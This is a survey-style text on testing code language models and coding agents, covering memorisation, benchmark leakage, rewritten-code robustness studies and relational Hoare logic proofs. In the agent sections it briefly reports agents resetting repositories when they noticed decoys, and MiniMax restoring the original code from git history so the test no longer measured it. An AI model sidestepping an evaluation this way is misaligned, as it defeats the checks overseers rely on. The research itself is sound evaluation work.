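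False hints remained a problem for o3-mini, and more reasoning effort made it worse. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B nearly always reached the right answer despite the hint, but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning nearly tripled in length. On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B worked out the correct output, noted that the hint was different, and rechecked its work for more than 32,000 tokens. One of these attempts ended with "Hmm" repeated over 12,000 times.

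Some models without built-in reasoning now also lose little accuracy on rewritten code. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 90.0% and 90.5% on obfuscated code, about three points below their scores on plain code. Having a model first restore the code to a readable form lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

Misleading names can still affect strong models when the task is to recover what a program is for. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, reconstructed obfuscated code and kept plausible but wrong names. The model had some reason to use the names, since they are normally the best evidence of a programmer's intent, but it should have dropped them when the code contradicted them.

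## Telling memorised code from general skill

GPT-5.2's score on CRUXEval fell when only the prompt changed, which suggests that the model had memorised some of the published questions. A score like that combines recall with reasoning, and only reasoning helps with new code.

Clones can help separate memorisation from general skill because they change the text a model might have stored. Suppose a training file contained `even_stats` followed by `assert even_stats([1, 2, 4]) == (6, 2)`. A model that had stored only this text could complete the assertion, but would probably fail once placeholders replaced the names. A model that can trace the function's loop would answer both versions correctly.

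Lower accuracy on the clone doesn't prove memorisation. The clone may take more steps to trace, as flattened code did for both students and models. It may also look unlike the code in the training data, which can lower accuracy even for a model that wasn't trained on the original.

### Controls

The most useful control is a set of originals that the model cannot have seen, rewritten by the same rules. Let S and S′ be the model's accuracy on seen programs before and after rewriting, and U and U′ its accuracy on unseen ones. The loss that familiarity explains is roughly

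(S − S′) − (U − U′)

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when seen programs are rewritten, and from 75% to 60% when unseen ones are, the drop is 20 points on seen programs and 15 on unseen ones. The 5-point difference is attributed to memorisation, and the other 15 points come from the rewriting itself.

The subtraction works only if the two sets are about equally hard, the rewriting affects them in the same way, and the score on the unseen programs is high enough for a drop to show.

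The tester also has to know which programs the model saw. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers search an open training set, deliberately train a model on the benchmark, or compare a model before and after training on particular files.

### Familiar programs, unfamiliar programs and changed answers

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, built two sets of list functions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. GPT-4o wrote the familiar set, which has 112 common functions such as sorting and searching. A program assembled the 100 functions in the unfamiliar set at random from a few basic operations. So many combinations are possible that the training data are unlikely to contain any of the 100.

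They then made one small edit to each program, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and kept only edits that changed the output. Where several qualified, they chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's, so that the edit wouldn't make the question trivial. These inequivalent twins have an advantage over clones as a test of memory. A model that recognises the original program can answer correctly from memory on a clone, because the output is the same, but on a twin the remembered answer is wrong. The tester can check whether the model gives exactly that wrong answer, an error Yang and colleagues call reversion.

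The table shows output-prediction accuracy in percent for five of the ten models. The reversion column excludes questions with true-or-false answers.

| Model | Familiar, original | Familiar, edited | Familiar, edited: reversion | Unfamiliar, original | Unfamiliar, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2023) | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
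| GPT-4o (2024) | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

The edits barely lowered the models' scores on unfamiliar programs, so an edit doesn't by itself make a program harder. DeepSeek-Coder's 54-point drop on the familiar programs therefore comes from their familiarity, and most of its wrong answers there were the original program's output.

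The experiment doesn't show what the model had stored. The edited functions kept names such as `binary_search`, so the model may have relied on the name. Many people have written nearly the same binary search, so the model need not have memorised any particular file.

Yang and colleagues also tested models on solutions from LeetCode, a programming contest site, split by date. One group was from May to August 2023, before the end of every model's training data, and the other was from August 2024 onwards, after it. DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 46.8% on the older solutions and 34.5% on the newer ones, while GPT-4o scored 91.2% and 89.4%. Editing the newer solutions still lowered GPT-4o's score to 79.6%. New contest solutions use old programming patterns, so even files that weren't in the training data can contain familiar code.

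In a second experiment, each model saw an original program and an edited copy, without being told that one was edited, and chose the one it was more confident about. o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time on familiar programs and 50.8% on unfamiliar ones. It could evidently tell the two versions of a familiar program apart, yet it predicted the outputs of both almost perfectly. A model can know a program well and still be able to work out a changed version, so the absence of a drop in accuracy on the edited version is no evidence that the program was missing from its training data.

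### A leaked benchmark and a fresh one

For some benchmarks, researchers can confirm the leak. *Unmasking the Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of restoring missing import statements. Java code posted online often mentions a type such as `Logger` without its full name, which could be `java.util.logging.Logger` or `org.slf4j.Logger`. The methods that the code calls usually show which type is meant.

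The standard benchmark for this task, StatType-SO, has 267 snippets and has been public since 2017. Dong and colleagues searched The Stack v2, the open dataset used to train StarCoder2, and found the whole benchmark there, including the answers. They built a replacement, ThaliaType, by generating 300 new snippets with Thalia, a tool for testing compilers. The new snippets use the same six libraries, so the models had probably seen the types but not the programs.

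To control for difficulty, Dong and colleagues also ran SnR, a conventional tool that infers types from a database of libraries and has not memorised the benchmark. Its F1 score fell from 93.4% on StatType-SO to 84.3% on ThaliaType, while StarCoder2's fell from 81.7% to 27.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.3% to 49.1%.

Memorisation explains only part of these falls, because ThaliaType has far more rare types than StatType-SO. Types that appear in fewer than 100 of the GitHub files searched make up 37% of ThaliaType's answers, compared with 2% in StatType-SO. Models do poorly on rare types, whereas SnR only needs them to be in its database. Dong and colleagues report recall for five frequency bands, so the last column corrects for the difference by weighting recall in each ThaliaType band by that band's share of StatType-SO.

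| Tool or model | Recall on StatType-SO | Recall on ThaliaType | ThaliaType, same mix of common and rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnR | 91.5% | 84.4% | 90.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 81.1% | 19.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 19.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.7% | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 37.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 44.5% | 79.6% |

After the correction, SnR does about equally well on both benchmarks. GPT-4o's gap shrinks from 50 points to 15, so most of it came from rare types. StarCoder2, the one model known to have trained on the answers, has the largest remaining gap, 38 points. Some of that gap may come from variable names. People choose names like `zone`, which hints at a time-zone type, while Thalia uses random words such as `pantsuits`. SnR doesn't use variable names.

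Dong and colleagues also rewrote both benchmarks by replacing names with random words, moving parts of expressions into new variables, and adding a random Java keyword as a comment on each line. The table gives F1 in percent before and after all three changes.

| Model | StatType-SO | ThaliaType |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 81.7 → 67.9 | 27.1 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 → 51.1 | 24.0 → 21.6 |
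| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.9 → 73.8 | 36.4 → 31.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 → 83.7 | 48.2 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 → 93.7 | 49.1 → 50.2 |

StarCoder2 lost 14 points on the leaked benchmark and none on the fresh one, as expected if it had memorised the leaked code. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. But GPT-4o-mini lost more on the fresh benchmark than on the leaked one, and Llama 3.1 70B lost about the same fraction of its score on each, so the code changes themselves seem to have lowered these two models' scores.

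The comparison is also uneven because renaming removed real clues from the StatType-SO snippets but no information from ThaliaType, whose names were already random. A better control would start from unseen snippets written by people.

### Renewing a benchmark by rewriting it

Writing a new benchmark every time an old one leaks takes a lot of work. *Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting the old one automatically, as often as needed. Its rules rename variables, split constants, exchange `for` and `while` loops, and add conditions that are always true.

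To test whether rewritten programs can expose memorisation, researchers deliberately trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, on the CRUXEval benchmark. Its score on the original questions roughly tripled, but the training gave it almost no advantage on a version that combined new loops, split constants and random names. This is strong evidence about memory of exact text, because the researchers knew the model had been trained on those questions. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, whose training data may contain the same program in many versions.

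Ten models then answered the original and rewritten questions. Renaming was possible for 785 of the 800 CRUXEval programs, and it lowered the scores of the seven models outside the StarCoder2 family by one to three points. The effect of splitting constants is less clear because the scores before and after cover different sets of programs. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.8% on all 800 originals and 46.7% on the rewritten versions of the 455 that contain a suitable constant. If the rewriting had done no harm, the model would have scored 47% on those 455 originals and 91% on the other 345. A gap that large is unlikely, so some of the loss is probably real, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

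Guan and colleagues also found that rewriting changed the ranking of models, which they take as a sign that leaked data had distorted the original scores. When the models translated CodeNet programs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder led the 14-billion version by 92.7% to 86.3%. After one combination of rewrites, the smaller model led by 58.9% to 58.2%. Those percentages fit 56 programs with five answers each, which would make the new lead two answers out of 280. After another combination, the 7-billion version led the 32-billion one by ten points, on what appear to be 93 programs. That change is harder to dismiss, but the larger model may just be worse at handling these particular rewrites.

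### Memorised logic in different text

Renewing a benchmark by rewriting it assumes that a model's memory depends on the original text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can reproduce what a training function does in code that looks different.

One study compared two checkpoints of the same model, saved before and after it trained on a set of files. It tested them on functions of 10 to 50 lines from those files, chosen for specific logic, such as hard-coded business rules, that a model would be unlikely to guess. Each checkpoint received a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, and had to write the function body. A coding agent ran the original and both completions on about ten inputs and compared return values, errors, changes to data and other effects.

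Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- the later checkpoint's version matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs;
- its text was not close to the original's (a BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences, below 0.75);
- the earlier checkpoint's version did not reach 80%.

The last condition matters because a model can often write the expected code without having seen it. The earlier checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, already matched up to 6.3% of the functions in one language.

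Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and language. In one example, the training function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later checkpoint reproduced these values in a restructured function that matched the training function on 80% of the inputs but had a BLEU score of only 0.26. The earlier checkpoint's function matched on none. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code.

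Many of these functions had similar functions in the training data. For Python, the functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in different text had on average 83 near-duplicates in meaning but fewer than one in wording. Functions it did not reproduce had 14 near-duplicates in meaning. The model had in effect trained on groups of clones, which may be how it learned the logic separately from any one version of the text.

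So a model that passes a Type-2 or Type-3 test may still be relying on memory. Renaming identifiers in a benchmark program or swapping its declarations produces another variant of a program the model may already know in many versions, especially if it solves a popular contest problem. Meeus and colleagues tested models on writing code, not on answering questions about it, so applying their findings to clone tests is an inference, though a natural one.

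Their rates don't measure how often this happens on benchmarks, because they selected functions that are hard to guess and an 80% match falls short of functional equivalence. As they acknowledge, the later checkpoint had also trained on much more than the selected functions, so some of its successes may reflect better programming skill. But this doesn't explain the city values well, since general skill would not supply them.

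### Rewriting that changed almost nothing

Some benchmarks show no sign that models depend on the exact text. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on adding logging statements, which record what a program does as it runs. It used 744 cases in six programming languages in which a developer had added a logging statement to an existing function. The model saw the function before the change and had to choose the new statement's position, severity, message and variables.

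Zhong and colleagues then rewrote the functions and repeated the test. The overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by −0.006 on average (95% confidence interval −0.019 to 0.006). Python fell by 0.037, while C++ rose by 0.016 and Java by 0.010. The score for choosing the severity level rose by 0.017. If the models had been relying on memorised functions, scores should have fallen in most languages. Zhong and colleagues conclude that memory of the exact text is unlikely to be the main reason for the results.

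That conclusion is sound for exact text, but the rewrites were mild. They added parentheses, wrote 1024 as `0x400`, removed comments or rearranged an `else if`. They didn't rename anything. No rule applied to 119 of the 744 functions, so those stayed unchanged. A model that had learned a project's class and method names could have recognised the project in both versions.

The test also covered only the harder half of the benchmark, the logging lines that developers had added later. The models' average score on these was 0.31, compared with about 0.48 on lines that already existed in the projects. Some of the higher score may come from memorisation, but Zhong and colleagues did not rewrite that half to check. Completing finished code may also be easier, since the surrounding code was written with the missing line in place.

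### When the training data are unknown

Outsiders cannot search the training data or compare checkpoints of most commercial models. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, therefore try to infer memorisation from behaviour. They alter the input a little more at each step and record the largest single drop in performance. They expect performance to decline suddenly if the model has memorised the text and gradually if it is using general skill.

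Djiré and colleagues measured the sensitivity of eight open models on 19 benchmarks. Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks. They suggest that the models are generalising on Defects4J, but note that a high score can come from a gap in the model's knowledge as well as from memorisation. A low score is ambiguous too, because answers that are poor at every step cannot get much worse.

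Other evidence on the same benchmark suggests the opposite. *ASAD* (2026), which describes a system of debugging agents, cites studies that rank Defects4J highest for memorisation risk, though the risk is lower in newer models. The paper argues that its models cannot have relied on memory because they fixed at most 32.5% of the bugs. However, training on the answers doesn't guarantee a near-perfect score. StarCoder2 had trained on every StatType-SO snippet with its answers and still missed 19% of the types.

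A tester can also prompt a model to continue a benchmark question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have had their main training but not the later tuning, reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from the prompt. This is direct evidence of a leak. A model that fails to reproduce a question may still have learned its logic, as the results of Meeus and colleagues show.

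Without such evidence, a lower score on verified clones shows that the original score overstated how well the model handles the same programs in other forms. The tester can't tell why the score fell without also measuring the drop on comparable programs the model hasn't seen. A stable score shows that the model didn't need the exact text, but the model may still have memorised the algorithm, which Type-2 and Type-3 clones share with the original, or the answer, which every clone shares.

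A model that solves a rewritten version of an old problem may still fail on a new one, just as some trained clone detectors failed on functionalities they hadn't seen in training. A tester who doesn't know the model's training data will learn most from problems written after its release, each paired with a functionally equivalent clone and a similar program that behaves differently.

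## Agents working on rewritten repositories

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Developers give agents whole repositories and ask them to fix a reported bug. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from real bug reports on GitHub. Each task has some tests that fail because of the bug and others that already pass. An agent resolves the task if all of them pass when it finishes.

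Agents have an advantage over models that must answer in a single turn, because they can run a function when unsure what it returns and try again if a change makes a test fail. But agents also depend on names to find code, which a model reading one short function doesn't need to do. A large project has thousands of files, and an agent finds the right one mostly by searching for words from the bug report. If a rewrite changes those words or puts them in other files, the agent can go wrong before it reads the relevant code.

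### Rewrites that are unsafe in a repository

A short function usually contains everything needed to check whether a rewriting rule can be applied to it safely. In a repository, the fact that makes a rewrite unsafe may be in a different file. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in Python projects.

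One of the rewrite rules turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop that calls Python's built-in `iter` and `next` functions. If a project's own `next` function shadows the built-in one, the rewritten loop calls the wrong function.

Swapping the operands of `+` can change the result too. `a + b` and `b + a` are equal for numbers, but `"ab" + "cd"` gives `"abcd"` while `"cd" + "ab"` gives `"cdab"`. Programmers can also define `+` however they like for their own types. Python code often doesn't state types, so the rule has to infer them, and it leaves the expression unchanged if it can't.

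Programs can also inspect themselves:

```python
def settings():
    host = "localhost"
    port = 8080
    return locals()
```

`locals()` returns a dictionary of the function's variables, so inserting an unused variable adds an entry to the result. Some libraries read the list of a class's methods, so adding a method can change what the program does even if no code calls it.

Such cases are rare, but a rewritten repository contains thousands of edits, so a rare exception to a rule will probably occur somewhere in it. Mahmud and colleagues make their rules skip any place where the conditions can't be confirmed. They applied each of their 14 transformations separately, everywhere it fit in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test's outcome changed. They also ran each task's own tests on every rewritten repository before using it.

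Tests can still miss a rewrite that changes a program's behavior. The paper's conditions for swapping the two sides of a comparison don't exclude operands with side effects. For example, swapping the sides of `next(it) < next(it)` gives `next(it) > next(it)`. If the next two items are 1 and 2, the result changes from true to false.

Renaming is harder still, because names also appear outside the code. For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) built a renaming tool for Java projects. A configuration file or a database may refer to a class by name, and other projects may call its public methods, so the tool leaves such names unchanged. It still renamed about 900 identifiers per task. The bug report and the tests had to use the new names too. In some projects the tool missed a few uses of a renamed method,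 so Drăgoi had an agent fix the compilation errors and reviewed the fixes by hand.

### Variants drawn from a stated distribution

A repository has an enormous number of equivalent variants, and an agent's score depends on which ones the tester chooses. Mahmud and colleagues make the choice explicit. They designed a small programming language, VDL, whose programs rewrite a repository at random, so that each program defines a probability distribution over variants. The program in their experiments works like this:

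1. Choose three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each one, draw a number p between 0 and 1. Select every file that the reference fix edits, and each other source file with probability p.
3. In each selected file, apply the transformation to 70% of the places that meet its conditions.

The transformations include swapping the branches of an `if`, replacing local variable names with synonyms, and splitting a string in two. Two others add an unused string or an unreachable method containing a term from the bug report, so a search for that term also finds dead code. These decoys are limited to ten files per term, because without a limit the agents often noticed the changes and reset the repository. In the median variant, the transformations targeted about 7% of the source lines.

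The measure of robustness is a difference between two resolve rates:

Δ = μ(original) − μ(variants)

μ(original) is the probability that an agent resolves the task in its original form, and μ(variants) is the same probability averaged over the distribution of variants. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on the original and 15 of 20 runs on variants, the estimated drop is 90% − 75% = 15 percentage points.

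The average drop is a lower bound on what a targeted rewriter could cause. If random variants lower the resolve rate by five points on average, at least one of them must lower it by five points or more, and a search like CloneGen's or Auto-SPT's might find it. The bound applies to the true average, though, and an estimate from a limited number of runs can be too high. Ordinary refactoring might also do less harm than the average drop. Mahmud and colleagues count only six of the 14 transformations as changes developers might make, and the others produce code that few people would write.

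### Separating an effect from an agent's randomness

The same agent can resolve a task on one run and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. With a single run per task, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and it varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random choices. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of every task, and a one-point gain about 36.

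Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original of each task and once on each of 20 different variants. It might seem better to run the agent several times on each variant, to average out its randomness. But suppose the tester can afford R runs on variants and makes K runs on each. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's success probability from one variant to another, and ν the average variance between runs on the same variant. The variance of the estimated resolve rate is

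(Kσ² + ν) / R

which is smallest when K = 1. In the extreme case where an agent always succeeds on half the variants and always fails on the other half, σ² is 0.25 and ν is 0. Twenty variants with one run each give a standard error of 11 points, while four variants with five runs each give 25.

The experiment covered 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Four models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) each worked in two scaffolds. The mini-SWE agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has more than a dozen tools and can delegate parts of the work to other agents. There were 17,280 runs in total.

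### Small drops, unevenly spread

The agents resolved fewer variants than originals in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. If rewriting had no effect, a result that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. In six combinations the drop was statistically significant (its 95% confidence interval excluded zero). The table averages over the four models.

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Resolved, original | Drop on variants |
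|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.7 points |
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The average drop was about two points overall. The largest was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three tasks account for roughly two thirds of that drop, and the average loss on the other 23 was about 2.5 points.

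The ranking of the models by robustness changed across scaffolds and benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop in success rate of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the largest with OpenCode (5.2 points). Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and workload. That may be right, but some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance. At a success rate near 85%, the standard error of one combination's drop can be as large as two points, and the 16 drops range only from slightly below zero to 6.7 points.

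The paper acknowledges that the confidence intervals behind its significance tests are approximate and may be too narrow. A stricter bound, valid for any number of runs, has a margin of seven to eight points, which is larger than the largest drop. Effects on individual tasks are even harder to judge. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold showed a significant change, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance at a 5% error rate. Some of those changes were improvements, including one of 55 points.

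Rewriting increased the agents' effort more consistently than it reduced their success. Among runs that resolved the task, the number of steps rose by up to 9.9% and token use by up to 23.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, token use rose in all eight combinations. Part of this increase comes from longer files, since dead code takes tokens to read however well the agent understands it.

### What the failures looked like

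Mahmud and colleagues closely read 20 of the agents' records. They chose unusual ones, so the patterns show what can happen but not how often. In one run, Opus searched for a term from the bug report and followed several decoy strings that contained it. In another, it fixed the bug but also tidied the rewritten code, which made its patch larger and riskier.

In the clearest example of an agent misjudging equivalent code, Kimi saw a unit test fail on code with a split string, blamed the split, and submitted an incorrect patch. The split could not have caused the failure, because `"ab" + "cd"` and `"abcd"` have the same value.

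MiniMax checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had added the strange code, and restored the earlier version. It then worked on the original program, so the result did not measure its robustness. A tester could prevent this by removing the history.

### Claude Code and Codex on renamed Java projects

Drăgoi tested two commercial agents on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Claude Code used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-codex. Each task had three rewritten versions. The first renamed classes, methods and variables to plausible synonyms, the second also restructured loops and branches, and the third also reordered the methods. Each agent made ten attempts at every version.

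Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the rewritten versions, and Codex's changed by between −0.3 and +1.3. None of these changes was significant in a paired test, and all were smaller than the standard deviation between attempts at the same version of a task, which was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Drăgoi also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than some margin, here 2.5 points. The test ruled out a difference that large for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and was inconclusive for the rest. The thesis answers its title question with "in practice, most likely robust".

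The scoring makes this look stronger than it is. A run's score is the share of the task's tests that pass, and most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests. An agent that left the bug unfixed and failed four tests out of 200 would score 98, whereas SWE-bench would count the task as unresolved. The score is much better at detecting code that doesn't compile, which gets zero, than at detecting an unfixed bug.

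Drăgoi also contrasts the agents with models that answer in one turn, and attributes the difference to the agents' ability to run code and read the result. The contrast is weaker than it appears, because one of the two studies in that comparison, by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, reports a 70-point drop that is probably an artefact. Both agents did seem to explore more in the fully rewritten version, where they read about 15% more lines, but Claude Code's figure comes from only 13 tasks and Codex's could be due to chance.

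### Taking the familiar names away

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed names far more drastically and found larger losses. They put a translator between the agent and the repository. The agent might see the class `QuerySet` as `LedgerSuite`, and the translator converts the agent's commands back before running them. The real files keep their names, which avoids most of the dangers of renaming. Chen and colleagues also paraphrased the bug report, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the fix. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model resolved in mini-SWE agent.

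| Model | Original | New names only | All changes | Actions per task, original → all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

The new names caused most of the decline in performance. For DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini, more than 80% of the extra actions went into searching, reading and otherwise exploring the code. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, the agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones. It produced the same patch both times, so it could evidently understand the code once it had found it.

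To test whether the new names simply make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, which suggests that familiarity with the original repositories explains much of the loss on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence is thin, however, because GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes there, and a similar loss here would be fewer than five tasks, which run-to-run variation could hide.

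### Finding vulnerabilities by reading alone

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, studied rewriting code as a way to slow attackers' agents while a program's owners repair it. Each agent received a C or C++ project with a known security flaw and had to produce an input that triggers the flaw. They compared six synthetic rewrites, of the kind common in robustness studies, with 21 natural ones based on developers' changes to real projects.

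Over nine combinations of model and scaffold, the average success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after synthetic rewrites and 19.1% after natural ones. New models also did worse on rewritten code, and Claude Mythos 5.2 lost more than half of its successes under the natural rewrites. These results count against the objection that rewriting hurts models only because the code looks strange, since changes typical of everyday development lowered success rates more than artificial ones.

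The variants are less certain to be equivalent here than in the Python study. Zhu and colleagues ran each project's tests and replayed inputs collected over 48 hours of automatic testing. They then inspected 63 rewrites by hand and found 58 equivalent to the original. The other five handled a missing value differently, but Zhu and colleagues accepted them because the inputs in the experiment are never empty.

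The sample is also very small. The published success rates are consistent with about ten tasks, each attempted three times. The significance test treats the nine combinations as the sample, so it supports generalizing the harm from rewriting to other agents on these tasks, but not to other tasks. On eight further tasks, chosen at random, success rates also fell for all three combinations tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 66.7% to 36.6%.

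### Why the sizes differ

| Study | Tasks | Could agents run the code? | What counts as success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | 54 | yes | all tests pass | −2 on average, −6.7 at worst |
| Drăgoi | 25 | yes | share of tests that pass | −0.3 to +2.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | up to 500 | yes | all tests pass | −6.0 to −14.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 10 | no | the input triggers the flaw | −5.9 synthetic, −13.7 natural |

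Feedback from running code is one likely reason. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to read the source without building or running the project, which removed the advantage agents have over single-turn models. In 80% of the failures they analysed, the agent stopped after writing an input that triggered nothing, a mistake that running the program would have exposed. But no study tested the same agents on the same variants with and without the ability to run code, so the importance of feedback is still a guess.

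The studies also removed different amounts of information. Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, so a search for a class or function still worked. Drăgoi renamed classes and methods, but chose synonyms, updated the bug report to match, and changed only files near the fix. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the name `LedgerSuite` gives no hint that a class deals with database queries, and a programmer new to the project would also need longer to find it. The larger losses in that study therefore reflect both lost familiarity and lost information, and only the comparison with new tasks can separate the two.

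Testing an agent on tasks it has already solved can create a drop by itself. Mahmud and colleagues used tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved, and most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks were ones that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved. Even if the original version of a program is no easier than its variants on average, each version may happen to suit an agent well or badly. Tasks that the agent has solved will tend to be ones whose original version suits it, and a random variant will tend to suit it less. Running the original again doesn't remove this bias. Zhu and colleagues' eight random tasks avoid it, so it can't explain all of their result, but it might explain part of Opus 4.5's 6.7-point drop.

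Running each task more times would not make up for having too few tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which analysed single-turn coding problems, found that repetition can remove only part of a score's variance, because the rest comes from differences between problems. Mahmud and colleagues' intervals likewise apply only to their 54 tasks, not to the benchmarks the tasks came from. Money is the main obstacle to larger samples. Drăgoi's 1,960 runs cost about $1,200, or 61 cents each, and took more than 570 hours of computing. At that price, testing one agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 20 runs per task on the originals and 20 on variants, would cost about $12,000.

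## Asking for a checkable proof of equivalence

The tests so far grade only the answer, and a model can answer correctly because the programs look alike or, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found, through flawed reasoning. Reading the model's explanation is slow and doesn't always reveal the problem. A tester can instead ask the model to write its argument in a fixed notation and have software check every step.

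### Relational Hoare logic

The notation builds on Hoare logic, which takes its name from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A program's state is the set of values that its variables hold at some moment. A statement in Hoare logic says that if a program starts in a state with one property and finishes, it ends in a state with another. Relational Hoare logic makes such statements about two programs at once:

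C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′

This means that whenever C and D start in states that satisfy the relation Φ, either both run forever or both stop in states that satisfy Φ′. Functional equivalence is the case in which Φ is equality of inputs and Φ′ is equality of outputs.

*Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* (Benton, 2004) introduced relational Hoare logic to justify compiler optimisations. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) traces many of the logic's rules to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez.

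Loops are the hard part of most equivalence proofs. Both of these programs add up the first n even numbers, starting from 0:

```python
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + 2 * i
    i = i + 1
```

```python
s = 0
i = 0
d = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + d
    d = d + 2
    i = i + 1
```

The proof needs an invariant, a relation that holds every time the two programs reach the top of their loops. With a subscript 1 for values in the first program and 2 for values in the second, this one works:

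n₁ = n₂, i₁ = i₂, s₁ = s₂ and d₂ = 2 · i₁

The checker has to confirm three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when i, s and d are all 0.
2. One pass through both loops preserves it. The first program adds 2 · i to `s` and the second adds `d`, which is the same number. Then `d` grows by 2 and `i` by 1, so `d` is again twice `i`.
3. It gives the result. The two conditions `i < n` always agree, so the loops stop together, and at that point s₁ = s₂.

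These checks cover every n, while differential testing covers only the values tested. Leaving out d₂ = 2 · i₁ would break the proof, even though the rest of the invariant is true in every run. The weaker relation allows a state that never occurs, in which `i` is 3 and `d` is 0. From there the first program adds 6 to `s` and the second adds nothing, so the checker has to reject the step.

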